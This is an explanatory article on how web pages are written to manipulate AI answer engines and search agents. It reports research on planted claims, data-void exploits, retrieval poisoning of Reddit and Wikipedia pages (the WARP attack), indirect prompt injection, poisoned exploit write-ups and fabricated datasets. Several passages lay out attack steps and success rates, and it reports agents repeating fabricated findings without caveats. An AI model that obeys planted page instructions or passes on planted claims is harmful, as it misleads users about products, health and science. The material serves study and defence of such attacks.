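# Web content written by AI to manipulate AI readers and search agents

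## How AI systems search, read and answer from the web

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with search or Google's AI Overviews, searches the web and uses a language model to write one answer from the results. Its users see mainly that answer instead of reading through a list of links, as they would with a traditional search engine. Anyone with something to sell or a story to spread therefore has a reason to write web pages for the software, and language models can now write such pages at little cost. Some of the pages present honest information in a form that software can process easily, while others contain false claims, disguised advertising or commands aimed at the software.

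When someone asks an answer engine which antivirus program to buy, for example, where a manipulative page can take effect depends on how the engine works.

### One question, step by step

The engine begins by writing its own search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and that it may add the user's approximate location or details from saved memories. The antivirus question might become a search for this year's independent test results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded what the live ChatGPT website did with 80 real questions, 20 times each, between March and July 2026. Its fast setting, GPT-5.5 Instant, issued 1.45 queries per answer on average and never searched for the user's exact words. For questions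 in Chinese, it searched only in English in 69.6% of runs. The author of a web page can guess at these queries but cannot see or edit them. Famous brands still have an advantage, because ChatGPT writes brands it already knows into its searches, as Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?*

Next, the engine retrieves candidate pages, or only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each link. GPT-5.5 Instant fetched about 23 candidates per answer, and over 20 runs of the same question, 44.5% of the candidate pages appeared only once. Outsiders have a good deal of influence at this step because they decide what a page says and where it is published. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates attackers who publish their own pages from attackers who edit pages that search engines already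 favour. The second kind uses user-generated content, meaning pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. Neither kind of attacker controls the search engine's ranking.

Chen and Koudas tracked commercial questions through the engines' APIs for 90 days and compared pages from the same website. Pages whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation more closely received 15.5% more citations. But page properties together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the engine's retrieval explained 32%. These are associations, so a site owner who rewrites a paragraph may gain less than the 15.5% figure suggests.

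A model called a reranker then reorders the fetched material and selects a few passages to go forward. Companies disclose little about how their own products do this. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a simulated search pipeline for research, uses a common design in which the reranker scores each passage against the query separately and selects the highest-scoring ones. Under that design, a long page that is mostly about something else can still get a passage selected if one paragraph is well aimed at the query. The outsider controls that paragraph, but not the competing passages or how many are selected.

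Finally, the reader model, the language model that writes the answer, receives the surviving text along with the company's instructions and the user's question. It writes a recommendation and attaches links. GPT-5.5 Instant cited 6.5 pages per answer, counting some supporting pages that the user may not see as separate links. Among cited snippets, 16.9% had at least 500 characters, against 1.9% of uncited ones, though Jiang and colleagues do not claim that length causes citation. The outsider supplies some of the evidence at this stage but cannot control what the model learned in training, which also has a considerable effect on the answer. When Chen and Koudas gave models products with identical facts under different brand names, the names changed the ranking.

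### What a search agent adds

A search agent is a language model that plans and issues its own searches and may act on what it reads. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting of ChatGPT already behaves this way. On a smaller set of 30 questions, it averaged 11.8 queries per question over 3.2 rounds of searching, fetched about 74 candidate pages and cited fewer than eight. It also narrowed its searches as it went, naming a particular website to search within in 25.1% of first-round queries and 54.7% of later ones. A deep-research agent, which writes a long cited report, may repeat the cycle tens or hundreds of times.

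When an agent searches in several rounds, the text it reads in one round shapes its next queries, so a page can influence what the agent searches for in a way that is not possible with a single search. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT is asked about cancer drugs and might first search for the general field, then review the results and search for one named compound. An antivirus seller could exploit this by publishing a page that invents a performance score and tells readers to compare products by it. The agent may then search for the score and find more pages by the same seller. Luo and colleagues tested a planted, fictitious metric in 3,520 runs in an offline sandbox, with no live product involved. The metric made their chosen target the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while page rewriting and planted instructions on the same budget had almost no effect.

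Agents can also act for users. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can enter a name and email address in a restaurant booking, and the user confirms the details. Google's guide for website owners describes browser agents that book reservations or compare product specifications, and mentions an emerging standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, that will let search agents do more. An agent with authority to pay could buy the antivirus licence. The text of a web page would then affect where the money goes, perhaps before the buyer has read any answer.

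### Exposure, citation and mention

Studies of manipulation count three outcomes: exposure, when the manipulated text reaches the reader model; citation, when the answer links to it; and mention, when the answer names what the text promotes. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured all three in a simulation with three open-source research systems. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write short passages promoting fictional products and services. Their software added about 13 words from a passage to the search snippet of a real page, but only after a system's own search had returned that page, so nothing false went onto the live web.

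One group of questions consisted of eleven phrasings of "best antivirus software 2026". In runs where a system was exposed to the altered page, Co-STORM cited the page every time and named the fictional product in half of its reports. STORM cited the page in 80% of reports and named the product in 60%. OmniThink, which keeps only the passages most similar to each part of its report, cited the page in 40% and named the product in 20%. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. OmniThink also named the promoted product or service least often across all topics, and again when the researchers added longer text to full Reddit threads.

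The rates over all runs are lower, since a page that the search never returns has no effect. Across all topics Co-STORM's search returned the target page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of those runs produced a mention, which makes 30.7% overall. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) gives the same relation for citation:

P(cited) = P(visible) × P(cited | visible)

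where "visible" means that retrieval passes the page to the model that writes the answer. In one of its simulated settings, with 30 competing pages and room for five, the target page got through 47.2% of the time and the model then cited it 91.1% of the time, or about 43% overall.

Mentions of a product can be reliably traced to planted text only if its name is otherwise unknown. Zhang and colleagues invented their products, so they could trace every mention to the planted text. A real brand can appear in an answer with no page behind it. Chen and Koudas found no supporting page for 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions. A marketer who sees a client's name in an answer after a campaign therefore cannot credit the campaign without comparison answers from before it, or to questions it did not affect. A link does not show that the linked page shaped the answer either, because an engine can attach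 a link to a sentence that the page does not support. For this reason, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates how often an engine selects a page from how much the page shapes the answer.

### Four routes into an answer

For the antivirus question, an outsider can try to reach the reader model by getting a planted claim (a false or promotional statement that an AI reader is meant to repeat as information) onto a page that the engine's searches are likely to return. This is easier in a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable content, because the page has little competition. On busy topics, the outsider can add text to a page that already ranks well. STORM's searches returned six publicly editable pages for at least two of the eleven antivirus phrasings.

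A page's wording can affect whether an AI system cites it. The reader model may receive several pages about the same antivirus program and link to only some of them. Researchers have added features such as statistics, quotations and an authoritative tone to get pages cited, and the rewritten page need not contain anything false.

A seller may care more about being ranked first than about the link. When a buyer wants one program, the reader model has to rank the candidates. An outsider tunes a product's description, often by trying many versions on a model, until the product moves up the list. Chen and Koudas found that even the order of the sources can change a model's choice.

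The remaining way to manipulate an AI reader is to plant instructions in a page, for example to recommend one program and leave out its rivals. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and such text already appears on live websites. The attack can work without persuading the model that the program is good, as long as the model treats the planted text as a command. If a search agent can send messages or spend money, the instruction may be to do one of those things rather than to change its answer.

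### Why the reader model is exposed

A language model receives the company's instructions, the user's question and the fetched pages as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part begins, but the labels are text too. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, so a shop's database can store a customer's comment without running it as a program. A model that reads web pages relies on training to report instructions it finds on a page rather than follow them, and training makes this likelier but doesn't guarantee it. Luo and colleagues call the boundary between the agent and the web the widest in the system, because outside parties control the ranking, any publisher can supply content, and what the agent fetches goes directly into the model's context.

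Planted claims do not depend on this confusion, because reader models are built to take facts from pages. Most systems leave the model to judge which sources to trust. Agreement among pages on the open web is weak evidence, because one author can write all of them.

Users are also poorly placed to notice manipulation. Someone looking at ten search results can see which sites are shops, skip unfamiliar ones and spot the same sentence on three of them. An AI system's answer omits the pages it rejected and sometimes the sources it used. In Chen and Koudas's collection of questions about home internet service, 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 95.8% of Perplexity's had no citations. These figures are from the APIs, and the consumer products may cite sources more often.

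### From search engine optimization to GEO

Website owners began tuning their pages for search engines in the mid-1990s, and by 1997 the practice was called search engine optimization (SEO). Search companies were already changing their algorithms to resist its abuses. Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages partly by the links that pointed to them, so some site owners bought, sold and manufactured links. Google imposed penalties, such as removing BMW's German site from its results in February 2006 for deceptive practices. It also released updates such as Panda in 2011, which targeted poor content, and Penguin in 2012, which targeted link spam.

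In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing or rewriting a page so that answer engines use and cite it more. An industry grew up around the practice. In a Wall Street Journal column of January 2026, Christopher Mims cited an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that chatbots were sending people to websites more than 230 million times a month, three times as often as a year before. Evan Bailyn, who runs an optimisation agency, told Mims that the agency places a statement praising a client on at least ten websites, typically those of its other clients. Bailyn sells this service, so his account of how well it works is not independent evidence.

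Practitioners disagree about how new GEO is. In a guide announced on 15 May, Google (2026) tells site owners that good SEO still helps them, because its AI features draw on its core ranking systems. That advice applies less to ChatGPT. When Jiang and colleagues collected five pages of Google results for each question, those results included only 6.4% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited, and 22.8% of the websites. Chen and Koudas report hardly any overlap with Google's results even for Gemini, Google's own model, when they queried it through its API.

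Much GEO does users no harm, so manipulation needs a narrower definition. A workable one is publishing text to change an AI system's output in ways its user would reject if told. An antivirus maker that presents its genuine laboratory results in a clear table also changes the output, but few buyers would mind. A buyer who learned that ten apparently separate recommendations came from one agency's clients would probably object, even if every sentence on those ten sites were accurate. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from optimization by the author's intent and find no difference in mechanism. The user's likely reaction is easier to reason about than a stranger's motives, but it is still a judgement, and where to draw the line remains in dispute.

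Unlike older search spam, this kind of manipulation can use a language model both to write the page and to read it. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted passages and also generated the reports that repeated them. Someone with access to a similar model can draft many versions of an antivirus review, test each one on the model and publish the version it repeats most readily. Li and colleagues observe that automated optimisers, some of which learn an engine's preferences and coordinate rewrites across many queries, are making this steadily easier to do at scale.

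## Getting a planted claim in front of an AI search agent

A planted passage has no effect until a search returns it, however readily a model repeats it in testing. Early research on planted documents mostly left this step out. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2025, targeted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer questions from a stored collection of documents. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, a few malicious texts in the collection could make such a system give the attacker's chosen answer to specific questions. The attack assumed that the attacker could write to the collection, which is often unrealistic when a company curates its own documents. Anyone can publish on the web, so the difficulty with a search agent is getting the page retrieved.

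Someone who does not control the search engine can reach the reader model by adding text to a public page that agents already fetch, or by publishing on a topic that has no other search results.

### Adding text to a page that agents already fetch

People can word a question on one topic in many ways, and an agent turns each wording into different searches. But those searches keep returning some of the same publicly editable pages. Zhang and colleagues built an attack, Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), that exploits this overlap.

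The researchers first measured the overlap by giving 176 questions to the open-source systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which searched Google through the same paid service. The questions fell into 11 topic clusters, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, which dating apps suit divorced men over 50, and which cryptocurrency to buy. They chose topics where people rely on community advice and where manipulation would be profitable, so the results do not describe web searches in general. Eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied between 16.7% and 23.4% of the pages the systems retrieved. More than half of those pages came from Reddit.

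A page is worth altering if it comes up for many phrasings, and the researchers express this as a recurrence score. Let Q be a cluster of related questions and R(q) the set of pages that an agent retrieves for question q. The score of a page u is then

ρ(u) = (number of questions q in Q for which u is in R(q)) / (number of questions in Q)

A page's score is the share of a question's phrasings for which it comes up. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 phrasings of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video scored 1. STORM found 163 editable pages that recurred for at least two questions in the same cluster, Co-STORM found 54 and OmniThink 40. The number varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 recurring pages about cancelling Xfinity but one about supplements for weight loss, where the researchers suspect that health authorities' websites dominate the results. A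 page with a high score may still rank low, or the agent may cut it before the reader model sees it.

The attack has three stages. In the first, reconnaissance, the attacker runs many questions on a topic through a public search engine and notes which editable pages appear repeatedly in the results. Next, the attacker writes a short passage recommending a product, in the style of the host page and general enough to suit any of the questions. Finally, the attacker posts the passage, for example as a comment under a Reddit thread or an edit to a Wikipedia article. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's wording, the agent's queries or the model behind the agent.

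Zhang and colleagues did not test the last stage on the live web because they considered that unethical. They used the simulation described earlier, which adds about 13 words written by GPT-4o-mini to a real search snippet. Two of their choices favoured the attacker. They picked target pages from the agents' own search records, whereas a real attacker would have to guess which pages the agents fetch. They also put the text straight into the snippet. On the live web, the search engine chooses which words of a page to show, and a new comment deep in a long thread may never appear in the snippet. A moderator might also delete the comment before any search finds it, and the researchers did not test how long such comments survive. However, they made the attack harder by always placing the text at the end, where some systems are least likely to read it.

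Their headline figure needs some care. In the abstract they describe the planted text as cited in 38–51% of generated reports. In the introduction, 38–51% is the rate at which reports mention the product, counting only runs in which the search returned the altered snippet. The results tables agree with the introduction. They separate exposure (E) from mention (M):

| System | Exposure, Pr[E] | Mention given exposure, Pr[M given E] | Mention over all runs, Pr[M] |
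|---|---|---|---|
| *One page altered, about 13 words in the snippet* | | | |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| *Three pages altered, about 130 words in the full thread* | | | |
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

No report named a fictional product unless the search had returned the altered text. The overall rate is therefore a product of two rates, as it is for citation:

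Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M given E]

For STORM with one altered page, this gives 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.370, which matches the measured 37.1% apart from rounding. The share of all STORM reports that name the product is therefore about a quarter lower than the one-half a seller might expect from the abstract.

The formula also shows why altering more pages helps on some systems and not on others. When the researchers altered every page that STORM retrieved from the most promising subreddit or similar section of a site, exposure rose to 90.3% and mention given exposure to 56.9%, so 51.4% of all reports named the product. With OmniThink, the same change raised exposure from 57.4% to 86.4% but lowered mention given exposure from 37.8% to 23.1%, so the share of all reports naming the product fell from 21.7% to 20.0%. OmniThink's similarity filter probably explains its lower rates.

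Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is exposure, meaning whether the agent's search returns the altered page. This holds for citation by Co-STORM, which cited the page every time its search returned it. But in about half of the Co-STORM runs that produced no mention, the search had returned the page.

The topic also mattered. STORM named a fictional roadside assistance company in every report exposed to text about it, and Co-STORM did so in two-thirds of them. For a fictional cryptocurrency, STORM's rate was zero and Co-STORM's was 30%. Each rate comes from few runs, but the gap between topics is wide. The researchers suspect that an unknown towing service blends into a discussion of local alternatives, while the model is more cautious about an unknown coin. Length also mattered for questions about cancelling Xfinity, the only topic on which they varied it. With eight words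 of planted text, Co-STORM cited the page every time but named the fictional service in only 15.4% of exposed reports. With a full sentence of about 21 words, it named the service in all of them.

The systems normally saw only snippets of Reddit threads because Reddit blocks their direct requests. Commercial agents may have better access, so the researchers also obtained whole threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end. The planted text then made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved. When they retrieved it, STORM and OmniThink mentioned the planted claim only modestly less often than they had with snippets, and Co-STORM mentioned it no less often, because none of the three systems screens the content within a page after accepting the page. In the abstract, the researchers attribute these results to altering an entire subreddit, but the full-thread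 experiment altered three pages per topic.

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a subreddit about medical supplements reported that people were already trying this on them. In response, the researchers had Co-STORM answer 460 questions from subreddits where people discuss such substances, with text planted in the search snippets to promote a compound that does not exist. The search returned the altered text for 99 questions, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound. Because the questions came from the titles of Reddit posts, Reddit threads may match them better than they would match questions from people who have never visited Reddit. A 10% rate would still be serious, since the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved most of these substances.

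Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial products, so their evidence for those covers only which pages the products cite. Gemini Deep Research, Google's deep-research agent, drew 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%) from user-generated content. It cited 102 editable pages for at least two questions in the same cluster, with at least one such page in every cluster, and it cited a single YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. Gemini therefore has suitable targets, but it is unknown whether it would repeat text added to them. Almost a third of its citations to user-generated content went to YouTube, where an outsider can comment on someone else's video but cannot rewrite its title or description. OpenAI's deep-research agent cited user-generated content in only three of 748 citations. Its search may not return such pages, or it may read them without citing them, and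 the risks would differ between the two cases.

### Publishing where nothing else exists

When there is no busy thread to add to, an attacker can pick or invent a subject that no reliable source has covered and wait for someone to ask about it. The researchers Golebiewski and boyd first described this use of such gaps, known as data voids, in traditional search engines.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web with 56 data voids they created, using five strategies from Golebiewski and boyd. An attacker can attach a false detail to breaking news before reliable reports appear, coin a new term, revive an old term with a new meaning, reword a familiar concept so that searches miss existing writing about it, or write for a loaded question that reputable sites have never addressed. One page claimed that the small aircraft at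 the Singapore Airshow 2026 were always red, another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and a third described governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. The researchers kept the claims harmless in case a stranger found them.

ChatGPT-5.2 wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each void, and two of the researchers checked every page. Each page contained distinctive invented details, such as a nonexistent study or professor, so that the researchers could recognise the material in an answer. They published 20 pages on a website more than six years old with links from other sites, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. They then asked ChatGPT about each void through its website, and Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro through their APIs. They had already checked the APIs against the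 consumer versions. The final results come from 504 answers collected 25 days after publication.

The attack succeeded in 31% of answers, where success means that the answer used the page's content, cited the page or listed a link to it. Of the 156 successes, 144 were citations. The type of website mattered most. The attack failed in all 135 answers about pages on the undiscovered sites and succeeded in 42.3% of the rest. Pages on the old website had by far the best odds, but the study does not show why, because that site differed from the new ones in age, links and indexing. Among the five strategies, breaking news did best and loaded questions did worst. The researchers suggest that news benefits from recency and that conspiratorial questions may trigger a model's safeguards, but they tested neither explanation. Page features that are supposed to increase citations made no detectable difference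 in this study.

Switching products would have done little to protect users. Gemini's answers used or linked to the planted page 33.3% of the time, and those of ChatGPT and Sonar Pro 29.8% each. But the rates varied by website. Gemini's rate was 78.3% for pages on the old website and 14.3% for pages on the new sites submitted to Google, while ChatGPT's was about 38% and 42.9%. Google had indexed both groups of pages within two days, so indexing alone does not explain the gap. The researchers' statistical model has no term for the combination of product and website, so it is unclear how reliable this pattern is.

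The attack succeeded slightly more often when questions sounded excited (33.9%) than when they were neutral (31.0%) or sceptical (28.0%). The study could rule out that tone or model choice doubled or halved the odds of success, but it could not detect smaller effects. Using more of the attacker's vocabulary had a larger effect. When the researchers added two more phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate on ChatGPT rose from 28.6% to 39.3%.

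Scepticism was more useful for getting a warning. The researchers counted any hedge near the planted material as a warning, such as a remark that no other source confirmed it. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 (26.8%) included one. The share was 41% when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral.

These rates apply to users who have already encountered the false idea. Every question contained the planted term or claim, because the researchers assumed the user had seen it mentioned in a parents' forum or a group chat. The study did not test broader questions, such as which supplements are safe for children, where planted pages would have competed with thousands of others. Of the 504 answers, 109 (21.6%) passed on planted content without any sign of doubt.

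In the best-known demonstration, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated his claim to anyone who asked, while Anthropic's Claude did not. He told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website does not get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points to a likely reason he succeeded anyway. Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic, so nobody else had any reason to write about it.

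A data void can also close once other pages cover the topic. In an anonymous comment of 25 February under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a reader pasted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described the contest as nonexistent and the article as deliberately fake. One unverified comment is weak evidence, but the change is plausible because several news outlets had covered the trick by then, so a search could return other pages. Most planted claims never get that kind of coverage.

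Unusual questions are not rare. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 were new to it. Many of those will be new wordings of well-covered subjects, so the figure is at most a loose upper limit on how often people search for subjects with little coverage.

An attacker can also use a busy public platform to post about a subject that has little or no existing coverage. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested this on ten live Chinese and English products, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao and Kimi. They first recorded 17,211 citations to see which websites each product cites most. The 20 most-cited websites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of all citations, depending on the product. They then tried to publish on 22 platforms tied to the cited websites.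 Fifteen had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting, and 18 either reviewed new posts within minutes or showed no visible delay.

The researchers next invented a concept that did not appear on the web and published posts about it through ordinary accounts. A language model helped write the posts from templates that people had checked, and each post included invented names, phrases or figures as markers. Within seven days, eight of the ten products cited the posts. The first citation took between 24 hours and more than five days. In the strongest case, the markers appeared in the text of 65.7% of later answers, so that product was repeating the posts' content as well as linking to it.

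The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five further pairs of matched topics, all with little competition, articles on platforms that the products already cited often appeared in answers sooner than articles on platforms they seldom cited. The best result on a seldom-cited platform took 20 posts. A self-hosted WordPress blog with 40 posts was still uncited after a week. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the method can change answers to arbitrary questions, and tests on low-competition topics would not support that claim.

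Different conditions may explain why the WordPress result seems at odds with Germain's success on a personal site and with the single pages of Guerra and colleagues. Guerra and colleagues waited 25 days and did not see crawlers associated with AI companies reach their old website until ten days after publication, so a one-week test would have missed those visits. The site's history probably matters too, since both Germain and Guerra's team used websites that existed before the experiment. For someone in a hurry, posting on a platform that answer engines already cite looks more dependable.

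Planting claims is also sold as a service. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The vendor put up 13 posts on five public platforms within 28 minutes, and within an hour one product was citing a post and repeating markers that no answer had contained before the purchase. This single purchase shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often it works.

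### What makes a planted claim believed

The reader model may disregard a planted claim that reaches it. About half of the exposed reports in the WARP simulation left out the fictional product, and in Guerra and colleagues' study, planted conspiracy theories were much less successful than false news details.

A page about an unknown company has more influence than a page about a famous one, partly because of what the model learned in training. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that an established brand's visibility depends largely on what the model already believes about it, while a niche brand has a consistent position only if the search finds evidence about it.

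Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, examined the same question with AI security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and read other people's accounts of how to exploit them. The researchers spent 30 to 60 minutes writing each of several plausible accounts that contained a false claim, typically that some protection blocks an attack that actually works. An agent that accepts the claim gives up on a real weakness or follows a method that fails. They tested agents on 11 practice hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities, using two generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and checked some results on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

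The agents did not come across these accounts on the web. In one set of tests, the researchers gave the agent the false account together with the relevant files. In another, the agent searched a private copy of a knowledge base holding 8,651 accounts, and where necessary the researchers withheld the correct ones so that the agent would not find them alongside the false one. The study therefore measures whether an agent accepts a claim once it has it, and provides little evidence of how often a false account posted on a public site would reach an agent.

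The researchers sort claims by what the agent could use to refute them, and call the division the Verification Boundary. Write S for the material the agent can inspect, such as source code, and K for what the model knows from training. A claim c then falls into one of three levels:

- L1 if S is enough to confirm or refute c
- L2 if S does not settle c, but K is enough to judge whether c is plausible
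- L3 if neither S nor K is enough

Agents almost always rejected L1 claims and accepted L3 claims nearly every time. Results for L2 claims depended on the model, with the newer Claude rejecting some that the older one had accepted. L3 claims usually concerned how an outside component behaves when it runs, which the agent could not see in its files. None of the agents checked the component's exact version or ran a test to find out.

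The pattern is clearest for the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 always rejected the false claim for three well-known ones, including the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, and always accepted it for seven of the eight that became public after its training data ended. The exception was a flaw in Redis, a database program, where Opus 4.6 used specific knowledge of the software to reject a claim that an earlier model had accepted. The levels are less predictive than they seem, because the researchers assigned them for these vulnerabilities partly according to which claims the model had accepted. The contrast between old and new vulnerabilities avoids this problem, because the publication dates did not depend on the model's answers.

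Style also helped. In pilot rounds, the most effective accounts used a first-person story, precise invented figures, and a passage that named the correct approach before explaining why it supposedly fails. But the false claims worked best when the agent could not check them, so style seems to have mattered less than the lack of contrary evidence.

This fits the data-void results reasonably well. A model asked about an invented term has no other page to compare with the planted one and no memory of the term, so it can only judge whether the claim sounds plausible. A conspiracy theory about governments and 5G towers sounds less plausible than red aircraft at an air show, so the model is more likely to reject it. This may also explain why a fictional cryptocurrency did worse than a fictional towing service.

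But an agent can have contrary evidence and still accept a planted claim. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested AI research agents, which look for data, analyse it and write up the findings. The researchers took genuine datasets on five subjects, including traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia and the safety of self-driving cars, and produced altered versions designed to overturn or exaggerate the genuine finding. Each altered version came with a misleading description. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

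Here the agents found the false material themselves. Their instructions didn't mention a dataset, and they ran real searches of four repositories where scientists share data and code (GitHub, Hugging Face, the Open Science Framework and Kaggle). To keep the false material from the public, the researchers stored it in private accounts and altered the repositories' replies so that the files looked public to the agents. Over 450 runs, the agents retrieved the altered dataset 84.2% of the time. They presented the false finding without caveats in the final write-up in 49.6% of runs, and flagged the manipulation in only 6%. By these figures, agents that retrieved the altered dataset reported its false finding without caveats about 59% of the time.

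A repository holds far fewer competing items on a narrow subject than the web does, which may help explain the high retrieval rate. The genuine dataset was also available, so these were not data voids. Some agents ignored it. Others retrieved both versions and questioned the methods of the genuine one while accepting the fabrication. Some credited the fabricated data with qualities its description never claimed, such as coming from a pre-registered study (one whose authors publish their plan before collecting data). The two false directions worked about equally well, so agents were not simply drawn to whatever they already expected. Codex was the most resistant, with the full false result in 31.3% of runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude and 62.0% for Gemini.

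A more critical prompt lowered the success rate without raising the detection rate. The researchers conclude that such prompts changed which dataset an agent retrieved but did not help it recognise the altered one. Guerra and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their sceptical questions left the success rate nearly unchanged but brought more warnings. ChatGPT had nothing else to retrieve when a user asked about an invented term, whereas the research agents had another dataset available and sometimes used it.

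Agents did better when the researchers gave them a scientist persona and required five checks on any dataset, including whether papers refer to it, whether its statistics look odd and how it compares with related data. No write-up then presented the false finding without caveats, although the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs. Disagreement with other datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values, were the best predictors of a high-risk rating. Agents in the earlier runs could have looked for both, since they had the same tools and the same access to the genuine data.

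## Rewriting pages so that AI answers cite them

Without making any false claim, a page's owner can also rewrite the text, usually with a language model, so that the reader model cites it earlier or draws more of the answer from it. The antivirus maker could keep the same test results and change only their wording and arrangement. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure the effect and a set of tactics for producing it. The KDD data-mining conference published the paper in 2024, and most later work on GEO uses its measure or its tactics.

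### How much of the answer a page gets

A traditional search engine gives each page a place in a list, so a site owner can judge visibility by rank. An answer engine mixes several pages into a few paragraphs, and a page may supply one clause or most of the text. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore measure the share of the answer's words that each source accounts for, and they give less weight to sentences further down, which fewer people read. For a source c in an answer of n sentences,

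V(c) = [ Σ w(s) × e^(−pos(s)/n) ] / W

The sum is over the sentences s that cite c, where w(s) is the number of words in s, pos(s) is its position in the answer, and W is the number of words in the whole answer. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half of its words. The researchers then scale the scores so that they add up to 1 across all the sources in an answer.

Suppose an answer about antivirus programs has three sentences. The first has 20 words and cites page A, the second has 10 words and cites both A and B, and the third has 30 words and cites B. By plain word count, A gets 25 of the 60 words (42%) and B gets 35 (58%). The position weights for the three sentences are 0.717, 0.513 and 0.368, so

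V(A) = (20 × 0.717 + 5 × 0.513) / 60 = 0.282

V(B) = (5 × 0.513 + 30 × 0.368) / 60 = 0.227

After scaling, A has 55% of the visibility and B has 45%. A's share is larger, despite its having fewer words, because the answer opens with it. The paper's notation is somewhat ambiguous, so the example takes n as the number of sentences and counts positions from 1. Counting from 0 would give the same final shares.

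The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven subjective qualities, such as its influence on the answer and how likely a user would be to click it. Neither measure accounts for whether the cited page is accurate.

### Nine ways to rewrite a page

The main experiment used a simulated answer engine. For each of 1,000 test questions, the researchers collected the text of Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer from them. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it using a single tactic, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. An unrewritten page had 19.3% of the answer, compared with the 20% each page would have if all five shared it equally.

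| Tactic | What the rewriting model does | Share of the answer (%) | Change from no rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation addition | Adds quotations from credible sources | 27.2 | +41% |
| Statistics addition | Replaces qualitative discussion with figures | 25.2 | +31% |
| Fluency optimization | Makes the prose smoother | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | Adds references | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical terms | Adds specialist vocabulary | 22.7 | +18% |
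| Easy-to-understand | Simplifies the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Authoritative | Makes the tone more persuasive | 21.3 | +10% |
| Unique words | Adds uncommon words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Keyword stuffing | Repeats words from the question | 17.7 | −8% |

Improving the prose and adding material that resembles evidence, such as quotations or statistics, helped most. Aggarwal and colleagues do not consider the gain from an authoritative tone significant, and conclude that engines are already somewhat robust to that kind of persuasion. Keyword stuffing, a technique from early search engine optimization, lowered scores. On Perplexity, a live product, adding quotations raised the page's score from 24.1 to 29.1 and adding statistics raised it to 26.2. These gains were about half as large as in the other tests, or less.

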